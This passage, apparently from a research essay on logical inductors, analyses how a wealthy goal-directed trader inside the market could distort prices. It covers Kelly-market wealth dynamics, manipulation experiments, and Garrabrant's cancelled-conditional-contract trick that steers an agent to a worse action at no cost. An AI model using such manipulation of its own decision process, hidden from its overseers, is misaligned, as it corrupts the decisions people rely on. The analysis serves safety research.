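which is the average forecast weighted by wealth. If the event happens, trader i's share becomes wᵢ · pᵢ/m. Otherwise it becomes wᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m). This is Bayes' rule, with a trader's share of the wealth in place of the probability that its forecasts are the right ones.

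Suppose one trader has a quarter of the wealth and forecasts 90 percent, and another has the rest and forecasts 50 percent. The price is 0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.6. If the event happens, the first trader's share of the wealth rises from 25 to 37.5 percent, and the price of the next such event is 0.65. Both traders' forecasts are unchanged, so the price rose only because of the transfer of wealth.

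In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders equal wealth and a random fixed forecast each of an event's probability. After 15 rounds, the event had happened ten times, and the traders with forecasts near two-thirds were the wealthiest. The distribution of wealth closely matched the one that Bayes' rule gives for those results.

They also proved a guarantee that holds for every sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses. It is stated in terms of log loss, which is ln(1/p) when a forecaster gave probability p to an event that occurred. The market's total log loss exceeds that of any trader i by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the trader's starting share of the wealth. If an excellent forecaster starts with a millionth of the wealth, the market's total loss can exceed the forecaster's by at most 13.8, however long the market runs.

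### How fast a better forecaster catches up

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, studied a similar market by looking at the ratio between two traders' wealth. Prices affect both traders equally, so they cancel out of the ratio. When an event happens, the ratio of trader 1's wealth to trader 2's is multiplied by p₁/p₂. When it doesn't happen, the ratio is multiplied by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). If the event has a true probability q each time, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

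q · ln(p₁/p₂) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))

per round.

Suppose one trader forecasts 0.9 for events that happen 90 percent of the time, and another forecasts 0.6 but starts with a million times as much money. The log of the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's grows by an average of 0.9 · ln(1.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.25), or about 0.226, per round. To catch up, the first trader has to close a gap of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, which takes about 61 rounds on average, typically give or take 19. After roughly another 61 rounds, the first trader is a million times richer than the second.

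Wealth shifts much more slowly when traders differ only slightly in accuracy. If the rival had forecast 0.89, catching up would have taken about 26,000 rounds. A goal-directed trader with a large head start could therefore stay rich for a long time against honest traders that are only slightly more accurate.

In the long run, though, even a slight disadvantage can ruin a trader if it keeps adding up. Easley and colleagues compare traders by regret, the growth in log wealth a trader has missed by not using the best fixed forecast in hindsight. They prove that a trader keeps a lasting share of the wealth only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. Suppose two traders are both learning the right forecast, but one's regret exceeds the other's by ln T after T rounds. The slower learner's average error shrinks towards zero, yet its wealth relative to the faster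 learner's falls in proportion to 1/T.

Wealth also reflects past accuracy, so it can be a poor guide when conditions change. In the model from *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), people die and newcomers replace them. Rich people who were right in the past set the prices, while those with more accurate current beliefs often die before they can profit. Traders in a logical inductor don't die, but new ones keep joining with very little money. If the hundredth trader joined on day 100 and faced a rich rival under the conditions of the 61-round example, it would need about 300 rounds to catch up. A goal-directed trader that had grown rich on an old pattern could spend its money in the meantime.

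### Equal forecasts mean no advantage

If a goal-directed trader and an honest trader make the same forecasts and follow the Kelly rule, every round multiplies their wealth by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. Suppose the honest trader starts with three times as much money. If the two take nearly all the wealth from worse forecasters, the honest trader will have about 75 percent of it and the goal-directed trader about 25 percent. Having a goal gives a trader no financial advantage. In this market, the goal-directed trader can become richer than the honest one only if it forecasts better or starts with more money.

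Both models assume that traders ignore their own effect on prices, but a goal-directed trader takes that effect into account. The claim that betting in line with one's forecast is the best way to grow rich depends on this assumption, but the ratio formula doesn't, because it only describes how money moves between traders. A trader that thinks an event is 60 percent likely, but bets as if it were 95 percent likely in order to raise the price, gets the same results as one that sincerely forecasts 95 percent. If 60 percent was right, it loses wealth relative to honest traders that bet according to that forecast.

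Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a Kelly bettor may come to hold most of the money despite a worse forecasting record, if the better forecasters choose their stakes badly. A logical inductor's market allows every method of choosing stakes that can be computed quickly, so it includes honest traders that choose their stakes well, but no rule makes the best forecasters do so.

The comparison works only if an honest trader with the same forecasts starts with a reasonable amount of money. Such a trader is easy to construct if the goal-directed program has a separate part that makes forecasts. Someone could keep that part, delete the planning and the goal, and add a simple betting rule, which would probably make the program shorter than the original. This may not work if the forecasts come from simulated agents that predict well only because it serves their plans. A program that copied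 those agents' forecasts would also copy their false ones. An honest program with equally good forecasts might then have to be much longer, and nobody has shown how much longer.

### Who starts rich?

Program length matters only if the list favours short programs. The proof by Garrabrant and colleagues doesn't require this and works for any computable list that includes every polynomial-time trader. If the designers put a goal-directed trader first on the list, that trader starts with half of all the money, and the market is still a logical inductor.

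Listing programs from shortest to longest gives short programs an enormous advantage. About a million programs have fewer than 20 bits, so a 20-bit program comes after about a million others and starts with at most about 2^(−1,000,000) dollars. If starting wealth instead halved with each extra bit, as weight does in the universal prior, the program would start with about a millionth of a dollar. The lead in the 61-round example was a million to one. At the same rate, overcoming a lead of 2^(1,000,000) to one would take about three million rounds.

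A short program can soften this effect by dividing its own money among many longer strategies. A theorem about limiting prices also shows that simplicity can count more gently. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence φ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some positive constant C, every sentence that has no disproof satisfies

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

This holds for every logical inductor, whatever the order of its list, although C may differ from one to another.

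A long program can also contain lucky guesses. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 sentences is true, no fast method can tell them apart, and each costs about a tenth of a cent. If 1,024 programs each bet everything on a different sentence, one will multiply its wealth about 1,024 times, as long as its order is too small to move the price. But specifying one of the 1,024 sentences takes ten bits. If each extra bit halves a program's starting wealth, the winner ends up only as wealthy as an otherwise identical program that contains no guess and makes no bet. A goal-directed trader could therefore make very large gains without becoming wealthier than a shorter, honest one.

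### How far can a given amount of wealth move a price?

In the Kelly market, the answer follows from the formula for the price. Let w be a goal-directed trader's share of the wealth, and let h be the average forecast of the others, weighted by wealth. If the trader bets as if its forecast were x, the price is

m = w · x + (1 − w) · h.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the trader can choose any price in a range of width w. With 1 percent of the wealth, that range is one cent wide.

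The wealth a trader needs to change someone's decision depends on how close the honest forecast is to the price at which that person would act differently. Suppose an engineer approves a bridge when the price reaches 95 cents. If the honest forecast is 93 percent, a trader needs about 29 percent of the market's wealth to reach that price. If the honest forecast is 60 percent, the trader needs 87.5 percent and has to bet all of it on the event. The requirement is so high partly because a buyer at 95 cents risks 95 cents per share, while a seller risks only five.

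A goal-directed trader can move the price more easily when honest traders bet cautiously. Many real gamblers bet only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting the full Kelly amount on a mixture of one's own forecast and the market price. The market price is then an average of the traders' forecasts, each weighted by the trader's wealth times this fraction. Suppose honest traders have 80 percent of the wealth, forecast 60 percent and bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, while a goal-directed trader with the other 20 percent bets the full amount as if its forecast were 95 percent. The goal-directed trader then has more than half of the influence on the price, which is 79 cents. The price would be 67 cents if the honest traders also bet the full amount.

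*Market Logic I* notes that, in a market with a limited total amount of money, a sufficiently wealthy trader could fix the price of a good by countering every order that would move it. Outside evidence can also enter this market as a fixed price, so someone who sees only prices could mistake the trader's bets for a newly revealed fact.

The formula for the range doesn't carry over exactly to Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, because its traders don't have to follow the Kelly rule, their wealth differs between plausible worlds, and many of their bets stay open for a long time or never settle. The general pattern still applies, because a larger budget allows larger orders and MarketMaker has to find prices at which the orders nearly balance.

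### Does every logical inductor have rich and poor traders?

A logical inductor built by a different method, without any budgets or traders inside it, would still have the same prices as some market that contains every polynomial-time trader. The argument starts with a single trader T that has a limited budget. T can't exploit the prices, so its possible gains are limited. The argument then adds a trader M that always places the opposite order. M's possible losses equal T's possible gains, so they are limited too, and M can have a budget large enough to cover them. The two traders' orders cancel at the given prices, so those prices balance the market.

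The same method works for all polynomial-time traders together. Each can gain only a limited amount, so their combined gains are also limited if each starts with little enough wealth. A single trader M can then take the other side of all their orders.

This result extends the market picture to every logical inductor, but only as a description of its prices. M needn't run in polynomial time, and it may hold most of the wealth. The other traders' starting wealth is also partly arbitrary, so we can't tell from the description how much influence a goal-directed trader has on the real system. If that trader were removed from the description, M could adjust its orders to keep every price the same. In the algorithm with TradingFirm, by contrast, the traders' orders help determine the prices, so removing a rich trader could change them.

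## How much distortion can a wealthy trader pay for?

The influence claim is weakest for sentences that the deductive process settles soon after they are traded. A trader that holds the price of such a sentence away from the truth loses money almost at once, most of it to the traders that were right. This cost is easy to calculate in the Kelly market, where each bet settles before the next one opens.

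### What one false price costs

Suppose a Kelly market contains $100. An honest trader has $60 and gives a sentence a 99 percent chance of being true. A goal-directed trader has $30 and makes the same forecast, but its goal is a low price. The remaining traders together have $10 and no information about the sentence, so they give it a 50 percent chance. If the goal-directed trader bet according to its forecast, the price would be 0.9 · 0.99 + 0.1 · 0.5, or about 94 cents.

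Now suppose it bets as if the chance were 1 percent. The price becomes

0.6 · 0.99 + 0.3 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.647.

To hold the price there, the trader has to sell about 84 shares at 64.7 cents each. When the sentence proves true, it pays out a dollar on every share and loses 35.3 cents each time. That comes to $29.54, which leaves it with 46 cents. Milder bets cost much less:

| The goal-directed trader bets as if the chance were | Price | Its money after the sentence proves true |
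|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1 cents | $31.56 |
| 80% | 88.4 cents | $27.15 |
| 50% | 79.4 cents | $18.89 |
| 1% | 64.7 cents | $0.46 |

The bet at 80 percent lowers the price by about 6 cents and costs the trader about a tenth of its money. The bet at 1 percent lowers the price about five times as much and costs the trader 98 percent of its money.

After the bet at 1 percent, the honest trader has almost $92, and the goal-directed trader can move the next price by less than half a cent. If the goal-directed trader always bets at 80 percent instead, its money lasts longer, but after ten such sentences it has less than 6 percent of the wealth and can hold the next price only about a cent below the honest price.

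### Small distortions are cheap

Distortion is expensive in this example partly because the traders are nearly certain of the answer. Easley and colleagues' formula for the ratio between two traders' wealth shows how the cost varies. If a trader's real forecast p is accurate but it bets as if the forecast were x, its log wealth falls behind that of an honest trader by an average of

p · ln(p/x) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − x))

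per sentence. When x is close to p, this is roughly (x − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), so halving the distortion cuts the cost to a quarter.

Suppose nobody can forecast a series of sentences better than 50 percent. A trader that bets as if the chance were 55 percent falls behind an honest trader by about half a percent per sentence. If it holds 30 percent of the market's wealth, it raises each price by 1.5 cents, and it can do this about 138 times before its wealth halves relative to the honest trader's. Betting as if the chance were 90 percent is eight times the distortion and costs about a hundred times as much. A distortion of the same size costs more near certainty. Betting at 94 percent when the best forecast is 99 costs over six times as much as betting at 55 when the best forecast is 50.

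A goal-directed trader therefore gets the most for its money when a small change in price is enough to change a decision. Suppose someone will act if a price reaches 50 cents, and the honest price is 49. A trader with 30 percent of the wealth can raise the price by that cent at an average cost of about 0.2 percent of its wealth. But if the person chose the 50-cent threshold sensibly, acting and not acting are nearly equally good at a 49 percent chance, so changing the decision does little harm on average. To cause a clearly bad decision, the trader has to move the price much further, which costs more.

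### A limit on the total

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove their guarantee about the market's log loss with a short argument about who ends up with the money. When Bayes' rule updates an honest trader's share of the wealth after a round, the logarithm of the share rises by the market's log loss for the round minus the trader's. If L is the market's total log loss, H is the honest trader's, and w is its starting share, then its share at the end is

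w · e^(L − H).

No trader can have more than all the wealth, so this is at most 1, and therefore

L ≤ H + ln(1/w).

Any distortion that makes the market less accurate than the honest trader also makes the honest trader richer. Such distortions can't continue once the honest trader has nearly all the wealth.

If the honest trader starts with a millionth of the wealth, the limit is 13.8 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Suppose the trader is sure of a series of true sentences that the market prices at 50 cents. The market's log loss on each one is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so it reaches the limit after about 20 sentences. The honest trader's money doubles each time, so by then it has all the wealth. At 90 cents, reaching the limit would take 131 sentences, and at 99 cents about 1,370. A single sentence priced at a ten-thousandth of a cent would also be enough.

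The same argument works from any later day if w is the honest trader's share of the wealth on that day. In the $100 market, the honest trader has 60 percent of the wealth, so total future excess loss is at most 0.51 nats.

The proof requires the honest trader to follow the Kelly rule, each bet to settle before the next, and every trader to cover its losses. It doesn't depend on the other traders' goals, so the same limit applies to a goal-directed trader that abandons the Kelly rule and plans around its own effect on prices.

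Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm instead caps each trader's gains. For the twentieth trader, with a budget of one dollar, the cap is about $6.3 million. Suppose this trader is honest and bets 99 percent of its money whenever a sentence it correctly expects to be proved is priced at 50 cents. If each bet settles before the next, the trader's money nearly doubles each time, so this can happen at most 22 times. If it bought only one share each time, it would gain 50 cents per sentence, and the cap would allow over 12 million such prices. The number of such prices is therefore tightly limited only if honest traders raise their stakes as they win.

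The limit also lets good predictions offset bad ones, because it adds them together. Suppose a goal-directed trader has found a pattern that no honest trader knows. It correctly assigns 99 percent to sentences that follow the pattern, while the honest trader assigns 50, so each such sentence nearly doubles the goal-directed trader's wealth relative to the honest trader's. One of these gains offsets the losses from three bets at 80 percent on other sentences that both traders would forecast at 99 percent. Seven gains offset the loss from one bet at 1 percent. The market's total log loss may be no worse than the honest trader's throughout, because its accuracy on the pattern makes up for the distortions, but that accuracy doesn't help someone who consults only the distorted prices.

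### When one decision carries most of the stakes

Log loss weights every sentence equally. In the $100 market, the bet at 1 percent adds about 0.37 nats to the market's loss on a true sentence. The same loss spread over a thousand routine sentences would be too small to notice. But suppose the sentence says that tonight's flood will pass a dam's safe level, and the operator will open the gates only if the price is at least 80 cents. Honest betting would put the price at 94 cents, but the goal-directed trader holds it at 65, so the gates stay shut. By the time the trader loses almost all its money to the honest trader, the flood has already happened.

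The limit on log loss gives a limit on harm, but not a very reassuring one. Suppose an honest trader is always certain and always right, and each nat of loss on the most important sentence does harm s. The total harm is then at most s · ln(1/w). If one decision matters a million times more than the others, s is a million times larger, and so is the limit.

A trader that cares only about the dam has no use for money afterwards, so the threat of ruin doesn't deter it. It can bet honestly until the night of the flood, and its wealth will grow as fast as that of honest traders that make the same forecasts. The honest traders' share of the wealth that night protects the operator. If they are certain that a sentence is true and hold a share h of the wealth, the price can't fall below h, whatever the others do. To guarantee a price of at least 80 cents, they need 80 percent of the wealth.

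### Does competition ruin manipulators?

Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that competition eliminates traders with bad forecasts, an idea known as the market selection hypothesis. A trader large enough to move prices might escape. Leoni's Maynooth working paper *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* studies a trader that knows how its orders will affect every price and plans accordingly, while all the other traders take prices as given.

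Leoni explains the result with an economy that is in one of two states each period, "high" or "low". The chance of the high state approaches certainty, but the manipulator believes the low state's chance does. She therefore sells her claims to goods in the high state and buys claims to goods in the low one. Her influence on prices may get her better terms, but she is still giving up goods in the state that almost always occurs, so she eventually has almost nothing left to consume.

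The general theorem applies when the rest of the market eventually forecasts accurately and the manipulator is as patient as everyone else. She survives if her forecasts also become accurate; otherwise her consumption shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that traders can bet on every possible outcome, that everyone's income stays between fixed limits, and that the other traders' preferences satisfy some technical conditions.

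The second half of the theorem is that a manipulator who forecasts well keeps her market power indefinitely, so competition removes only those who are persistently wrong. A goal-directed trader could bet accurately for years and occasionally place a false bet. In the Kelly market, a finite number of false bets reduces its wealth by a fixed factor, and it is never driven out completely if it leaves itself some money each time. Leoni's manipulator moves prices only to consume more, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a trader that knowingly accepts losses to influence a price, although the Kelly formula does.

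Selection can also favour an inaccurate trader if the accurate ones are too cautious. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004 draft) analyses a stock market with one trader that knows the true odds and one that is permanently too optimistic or too pessimistic. If both maximise expected log wealth, as Kelly bettors do, the mistaken trader always loses out in the long run. If both are more cautious than Kelly bettors, a moderately optimistic trader can take almost all the wealth from the accurate one, because its optimism offsets its caution and brings its investments closer to the amount that makes wealth grow fastest. So honest traders that bet too little could lose wealth to a goal-directed trader whose distorted bets happen to be closer to that amount.

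### Moving prices with very little money

The published version, by Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006), challenges the assumption that traders stop affecting prices once they have lost their money. The draft illustrates this with a stock that pays a single dividend D between 0 and 1, where low dividends are rare. Its price is measured in bonds that always pay 1. If one trader with log preferences owns everything, the stock costs 0.5. A second trader then arrives who wants to receive

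(1 − δ) · min(δ, D),

where δ is a small number. When the dividend is below δ, this trader takes nearly all of it. Otherwise it takes less than δ.

By the formulas in the draft, if δ is 0.01, the second trader has about 3 percent of the wealth, and the stock's price falls to about 0.25. The dividend falls below δ only once in 10,000 cases, but in those cases the first trader is left with almost nothing. Even a small payment would then be extremely valuable to them, so they will give up a lot of stock for bonds, which pay in full when the dividend is low. This makes the stock cheap relative to bonds.

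The same thing can happen gradually. In another of the draft's examples, an accurate trader and a very pessimistic one begin with equal wealth in a market that lasts 50 years. If the economy follows its most likely path, the pessimist has about 1 percent of the wealth after 25 years. By the draft's formula, the stock is still about 8.5 percent below its price without the pessimist, who continues to bet on rare disasters. In a later working paper, Kogan and colleagues explain that a mistaken trader's effect on prices depends on how much its share of consumption varies, rather than on the share's size.

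The calculation for a single yes-or-no sentence in the Kelly market still holds. Total wealth there is the same whether the sentence is true or false, and a trader with 3 percent of it can move the price by at most 3 cents. But a poor trader can still concentrate its money in an unlikely world. Suppose a goal-directed trader has 1 percent of the wealth and bets as if a sentence A had a 50 percent chance of being true, while everyone else puts the chance at half a percent. The price of A is then about one cent. If A is false, the trader loses half its money. If A is true, its money grows about fiftyfold, which gives it half of all the wealth and a large influence over later prices. Someone planning for that unlikely case would have reason to worry about this trader, even though it looks almost harmless overall.

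### Do manipulators attract better-informed traders?

Some economists argue that manipulators make prices more accurate. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009), a manipulator wants the price to be near a target. The other traders know the target's average but not its exact value, and they allow for the average, so it has no effect on the price. For example, if they expect the manipulator to push the price up by five cents, they discount it by five cents. A push of eight cents then leaves the price three cents too high, and a push of two cents leaves it three cents too low.

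A manipulator that trades for reasons unrelated to the truth tends to lose money, which makes knowing the truth more profitable. Other traders respond by gathering more information and betting more, so greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can improve accuracy.

*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, distinguishes this average effect from the effect of a particular trade. A manipulator that buys more shares raises the price if everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. But the post argues that everyone else behaves differently in advance because manipulation is possible, and that this makes prices more accurate on average across everything the manipulator might want, though not necessarily in every case. That average may be little comfort to the operator of the dam, who makes one decision on one night.

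### Experiments on price manipulation

Laboratory results depend heavily on whether manipulators bear their own losses. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues had volunteers trade an asset that would be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private hint that was right two times out of three, and observers who saw only the market tried to guess the value. Some traders earned a bonus if the observers guessed a particular target value, but they also kept their trading profits and losses. These traders tried to move prices but didn't make the observers less accurate.

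In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) gave manipulators much stronger incentives. Eight ordinary traders each started every round with 300 units of experimental money. In 16 of the 20 rounds, they faced a manipulator with 1,200 units, a third of the money in the market. The manipulator knew the asset's true value, and its pay depended only on how much money forecasters watching the market put on the wrong outcome.

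The researchers measured how well prices reflected the traders' hints by comparing each market price with the price that someone who knew all the hints would calculate. The correlation was 0.69 in ordinary markets and 0.59 in markets with extra cash but no manipulator. With manipulators, it fell to 0.02. Buy and sell offers that nobody had accepted still contained information, so the damage was not complete.

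The design favoured the manipulators, as the researchers intended. They ran only one session of each kind, so the same few people produced all 20 prices. Money also didn't carry over between rounds, so a manipulator that lost everything started the next round with another 1,200 units. The experiment therefore shows the influence of a rich trader on one occasion, but it can't test whether losses would eventually stop such a trader.

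*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports an experiment on Manifold, a working prediction market where people bet on questions about politics, technology, sport and other topics. Users couldn't exchange Manifold's currency for cash at the time, but they could turn it into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, the researchers randomly chose whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five points or do nothing.

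The pushes opened a gap of about 10 points between the average prices in the first two groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. By then 46 of the markets had settled, and the pushes had no detectable effect on their prices.

Prices recovered faster in markets with more participants. In markets with at least the median number of traders, traders reversed 33 percent of the change in the first week, compared with 17 percent in the rest. In markets whose questions also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, they reversed 47 percent, compared with 23 percent elsewhere, although the evidence for this difference is weaker. The researchers repeated the experiment with pushes of 4 points in 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. The initial gap of 8 points shrank substantially over six days but didn't close.

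A simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi suggests why prices don't return all the way. Its 11 traders are cautious and equally wealthy, and their forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. After a push from 50 to 55 cents, the traders bet against the new price, but none will stake enough to undo the push completely, so the price goes only about 40 percent of the way back. If the traders instead treat the new price as the correct probability, it doesn't go back at all. The price is harder to move when there are more traders or when they agree more.

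These pushes were also cheap, as expected from the formula for small distortions. Under Manifold's standard pricing rule, moving a price from 50 to 55 cents costs an average of about 52.5 cents per share. If the shares are really worth 50 cents, the expected loss is about 5 percent of the money spent. The researchers placed one bet per market, and they think someone who placed repeated bets of varying sizes could have a larger effect. They also suspect that a very large push would be less persuasive, so the results don't show that a trader could hold a price 30 points from where others think it should be.

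### Programs differ from human traders

Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on people who respond to an opportunity. In an early version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), traders can put effort into gathering information, and they care only about their average profit, not risk. A program on a fixed list can't rewrite itself in response to a manipulator. The list does include programs that spend more of their computing time on sentences whose prices look wrong, so a similar response is possible. But these programs can't borrow money or bring it in from outside.

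Suppose a trader has a ten-thousandth of the market's wealth and is sure of a series of true sentences that each cost 65 cents. If it bets everything each time, its money grows by about 54 percent per sentence. It needs about 16 sentences to reach a tenth of the wealth, which is too slow if the first sentence is the one that matters. A human expert with savings could place a large bet on the first day.

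Human traders may also discount a price because they suspect manipulation, but fixed programs don't necessarily do this. If most of the wealthy goal-directed traders try to raise the same price, and the honest traders bet only on their own forecasts, no trader subtracts the expected bias. The honest traders reduce the bias only as they win the others' money. Honest traders that treat the price as evidence, like the fractional Kelly bettors that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, correct even less of the bias.

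A coal company that wants to influence climate policy can cover its losing bets with profits from coal, year after year. A trader on the list has no other income, so it has to earn back its losses through accurate bets. This makes it harder for a program than for a rich company to keep distorting prices that settle quickly. But a company usually has other uses for its money, while a program may have been written to change one price and have no reason to save.

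Human traders also copy one another, which can make a false bet profitable. In *Guessing Games*, Sethi describes an account on the betting site Polymarket that spent over $40,000 betting that the US would strike Iran that same day. It paid an average of 15.6 cents per share, and the price rose as high as 55 cents while it was buying. The strike didn't happen, and the account lost everything. Sethi suggests that the trader may have known of a real plan that officials postponed. The trader may instead have wanted to look like an insider, so that others would copy the bet while a second account sold to them at the higher price.

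Trading rules in a logical inductor take only prices as input, so they can't identify suspicious accounts. Some rules may buy whatever has recently risen, and a goal-directed trader could push up a price and then sell to them. In a Kelly market, these followers lose wealth each time this happens, until they have too little left to pay for the next distortion.

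## When can a trader move prices without losing money?

The false bets in the $100 market lost money because they settled. The market may cancel other false bets, never settle them, or settle them only after someone has acted on the price. A price can also influence the event it is supposed to predict, so that the trader who moved it turns out to be right.

### Bets that the market cancels

A conditional contract is a bet on one sentence that the market cancels, returning the money, if a second sentence is false. This needs no special rule, because a trader can build the contract from ordinary shares. Suppose ψ costs 20 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 10 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and covers the cost by selling half a share of ψ. If ψ is false, neither is worth anything, and the trader has gained and lost nothing. If ψ is true, the trader owes 50 cents on the half share and collects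 a dollar if φ is true as well. In effect, it has bought φ for 50 cents on condition that ψ is true. The price of the contract is the usual formula for a conditional probability:

P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ).

An agent can choose between actions by comparing prices of this kind. The agent that outputs 5 or 10 in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a 2017 post by Scott Garrabrant, does this. Its rule on day n is

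Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and Aₙ = 10 otherwise.

Here Aₙ is the agent's output and Uₙ = Aₙ/10 is the payoff, scaled to be at most 1. Eₙ is the payoff the market expects, which is the price of a conditional contract that pays Uₙ dollars. If prices were accurate, the contract on 5 would cost 50 cents and the contract on 10 would cost a dollar, so the agent would output 10.

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads the agent to output 5 instead. One trader starts with most of the wealth. Every day it trades conditional contracts to keep the price for 5 near 50 cents and the price for 10 near zero. The agent outputs 5 because its price is higher. The contracts on 5 cost 50 cents and pay 50 cents, so the trader breaks even on them. The contracts it sold on 10 would have lost it almost a dollar each if the agent had output 10, but the agent didn't, so the market cancels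 them. The trader ends the day with the money it started with and does the same thing the next day.

Honest traders can't correct the price. A trader that knows the payoffs will buy the contract on 10 for almost nothing, but the market will return its money, so it never earns anything from being right every day.

### Does every step work?

If the trader has a share w of the wealth in the Kelly market and bets as if 10 were worth nothing, while everyone else knows that 10 is worth a dollar, the price for 10 is 1 − w dollars. The agent outputs 5 if this price is below 50 cents, so the trader needs more than half of the wealth to make the agent output 5.

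The trader would need much less wealth to cause a smaller mistake. If the worse option paid 9.5 instead of 5, a trader with 6 percent of the wealth could hold the price of the better option at 94 cents, and the agent would take the one worth 95 cents. In general, a trader with a share w of the wealth can reduce the agent's payoff by up to about a fraction w of the best available payoff, on every decision, without losing money. The trader can use the same money to back false bets on many options at once, since the agent takes only one of them.

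The trader also has to stay rich. In the algorithm that uses TradingFirm, the traders' total wealth stays below $3. If the designers gave this trader $1.50 and it lost nothing, the other traders combined would always have less than it does.

The trader can reuse its money each day only if the deductive process works out the agent's output and payoff before the next round. If that takes longer, the trader can still use the trick on days far enough apart for its earlier bets to close. The agent still outputs 5 infinitely often, so it never settles on 10.

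A trader might be able to keep the conditional price for 10 low while losing little money, a possibility the post doesn't discuss. This conditional price is the price of "the agent outputs 10 and receives 1" divided by the price of "the agent outputs 10". Both prices fall towards zero because the agent keeps outputting 5. If they are 0.01 cents and 1 cent, the ratio is 1 percent, even though the two sentences always have the same truth value. The theorems about what a logical inductor learns allow this, because they require the difference between the prices to shrink but don't constrain the ratio. But another trader could buy the cheaper sentence and sell the more expensive one for a certain gain of 0.99 cents a share. Someone has to pay for that gain, so the losses stay small only if the price of "the agent outputs 10" falls very quickly. That price also can't reach zero, because the conditional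 probability would then be 1 by the theory's convention, and the agent would switch to 10.

This detail explains a remedy that came up in the comments on the post. If market prices had to be consistent with everything already proved, the two sentences would have the same price as soon as the deductive process had proved them equivalent. The conditional price for 10 would then be a dollar, whatever the rich trader did. So the remedy works for this agent, whose payoffs are easy to prove. But the example represents harder decisions, in which nobody can prove in time what an action would lead to, and the agent has to generalise from experience. The remedy doesn't help with those decisions, because there is no proof to constrain the prices.

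A different design probably has the same weakness. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a scheme in which traders submit separate bets for each action the agent considers, and the market produces separate prices for each. The agent takes the action with the best expected result, and only the bets for the action taken count towards the traders' budgets. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals, which are false predictions about an action that survive because they stop the agent from taking it.

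### Where would the rich trader come from?

The construction gives the trader most of the wealth at the start, so it is not evidence that a trader could earn that much. It also gives the trader no goal. The trader makes the same bets every day, and nothing in the post suggests that it would stop if they had no effect on the agent. The construction does establish part of the influence claim, because a goal-directed trader that had grown rich through accurate bets could use the same contracts without having to spend its savings.

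One reader asked whether a trader with most of the wealth really represents the underlying problem. Someone replied that researchers often study a worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money, because nobody can analyse the behaviour of logical inductors very precisely. They thought it was a difficult question whether such problems correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but expected that they do, partly because the universal prior is malign. The example therefore relies on the malign prior argument, or something like it, to explain why a hostile trader would be rich. That argument is weaker in a market, where having a goal brings no financial advantage. However, the calculation with 6 percent of the wealth suggests that the trader needn't be as dominant as the post assumes.

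To fix this, the same reader suggested that whenever the agent faces a decision, the designers could add well-funded traders that bet on every possible action, so that the market gives each action at least some small probability. The reply was that this wouldn't cost the rich trader anything, because its contracts on 10 lose money only if the agent outputs 10, and raising the market's probability of that output doesn't make it happen.

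### Making the agent try every action

A more direct fix is to make the agent output 10 occasionally. In epsilon exploration, the agent first checks the market's probability for each of its actions. If the price of "the agent outputs 10" is below a small number ε, such as 1 percent, the agent outputs 10. It does the same for 5. Otherwise it compares expected payoffs as before.

The price of "the agent outputs 10" can't stay below 1 percent, because the sentence would then be true and traders would buy it. The price ends up very close to 1 percent, and the agent outputs 10 on about one day in a hundred, at times the traders can't predict. On those days, the contracts on 10 pay out.

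Under the Kelly formula, these payouts soon end the rich trader's influence. Suppose honest traders have only 1 percent of the wealth, and the rich trader bets just enough to keep the price for 10 slightly below 50 cents. The honest traders are sure that the contract is worth a dollar, so they stake everything on it. The market cancels the bets on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day the honest traders' money doubles. After six doublings, which take about 600 days, they have 64 percent of the wealth, and the price can no longer fall below 64 cents. From then on, the agent outputs 10 except when it is exploring.

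Garrabrant nevertheless thinks that epsilon exploration has major problems. The obvious one is that some actions are disastrous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an agent that has to explore will eventually press. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of pressing the button each day, it has a 63 percent chance of pressing it within 100 days.

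The larger problem is that an action may have different results when the agent takes it as an experiment. Garrabrant changes the payoff to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000,

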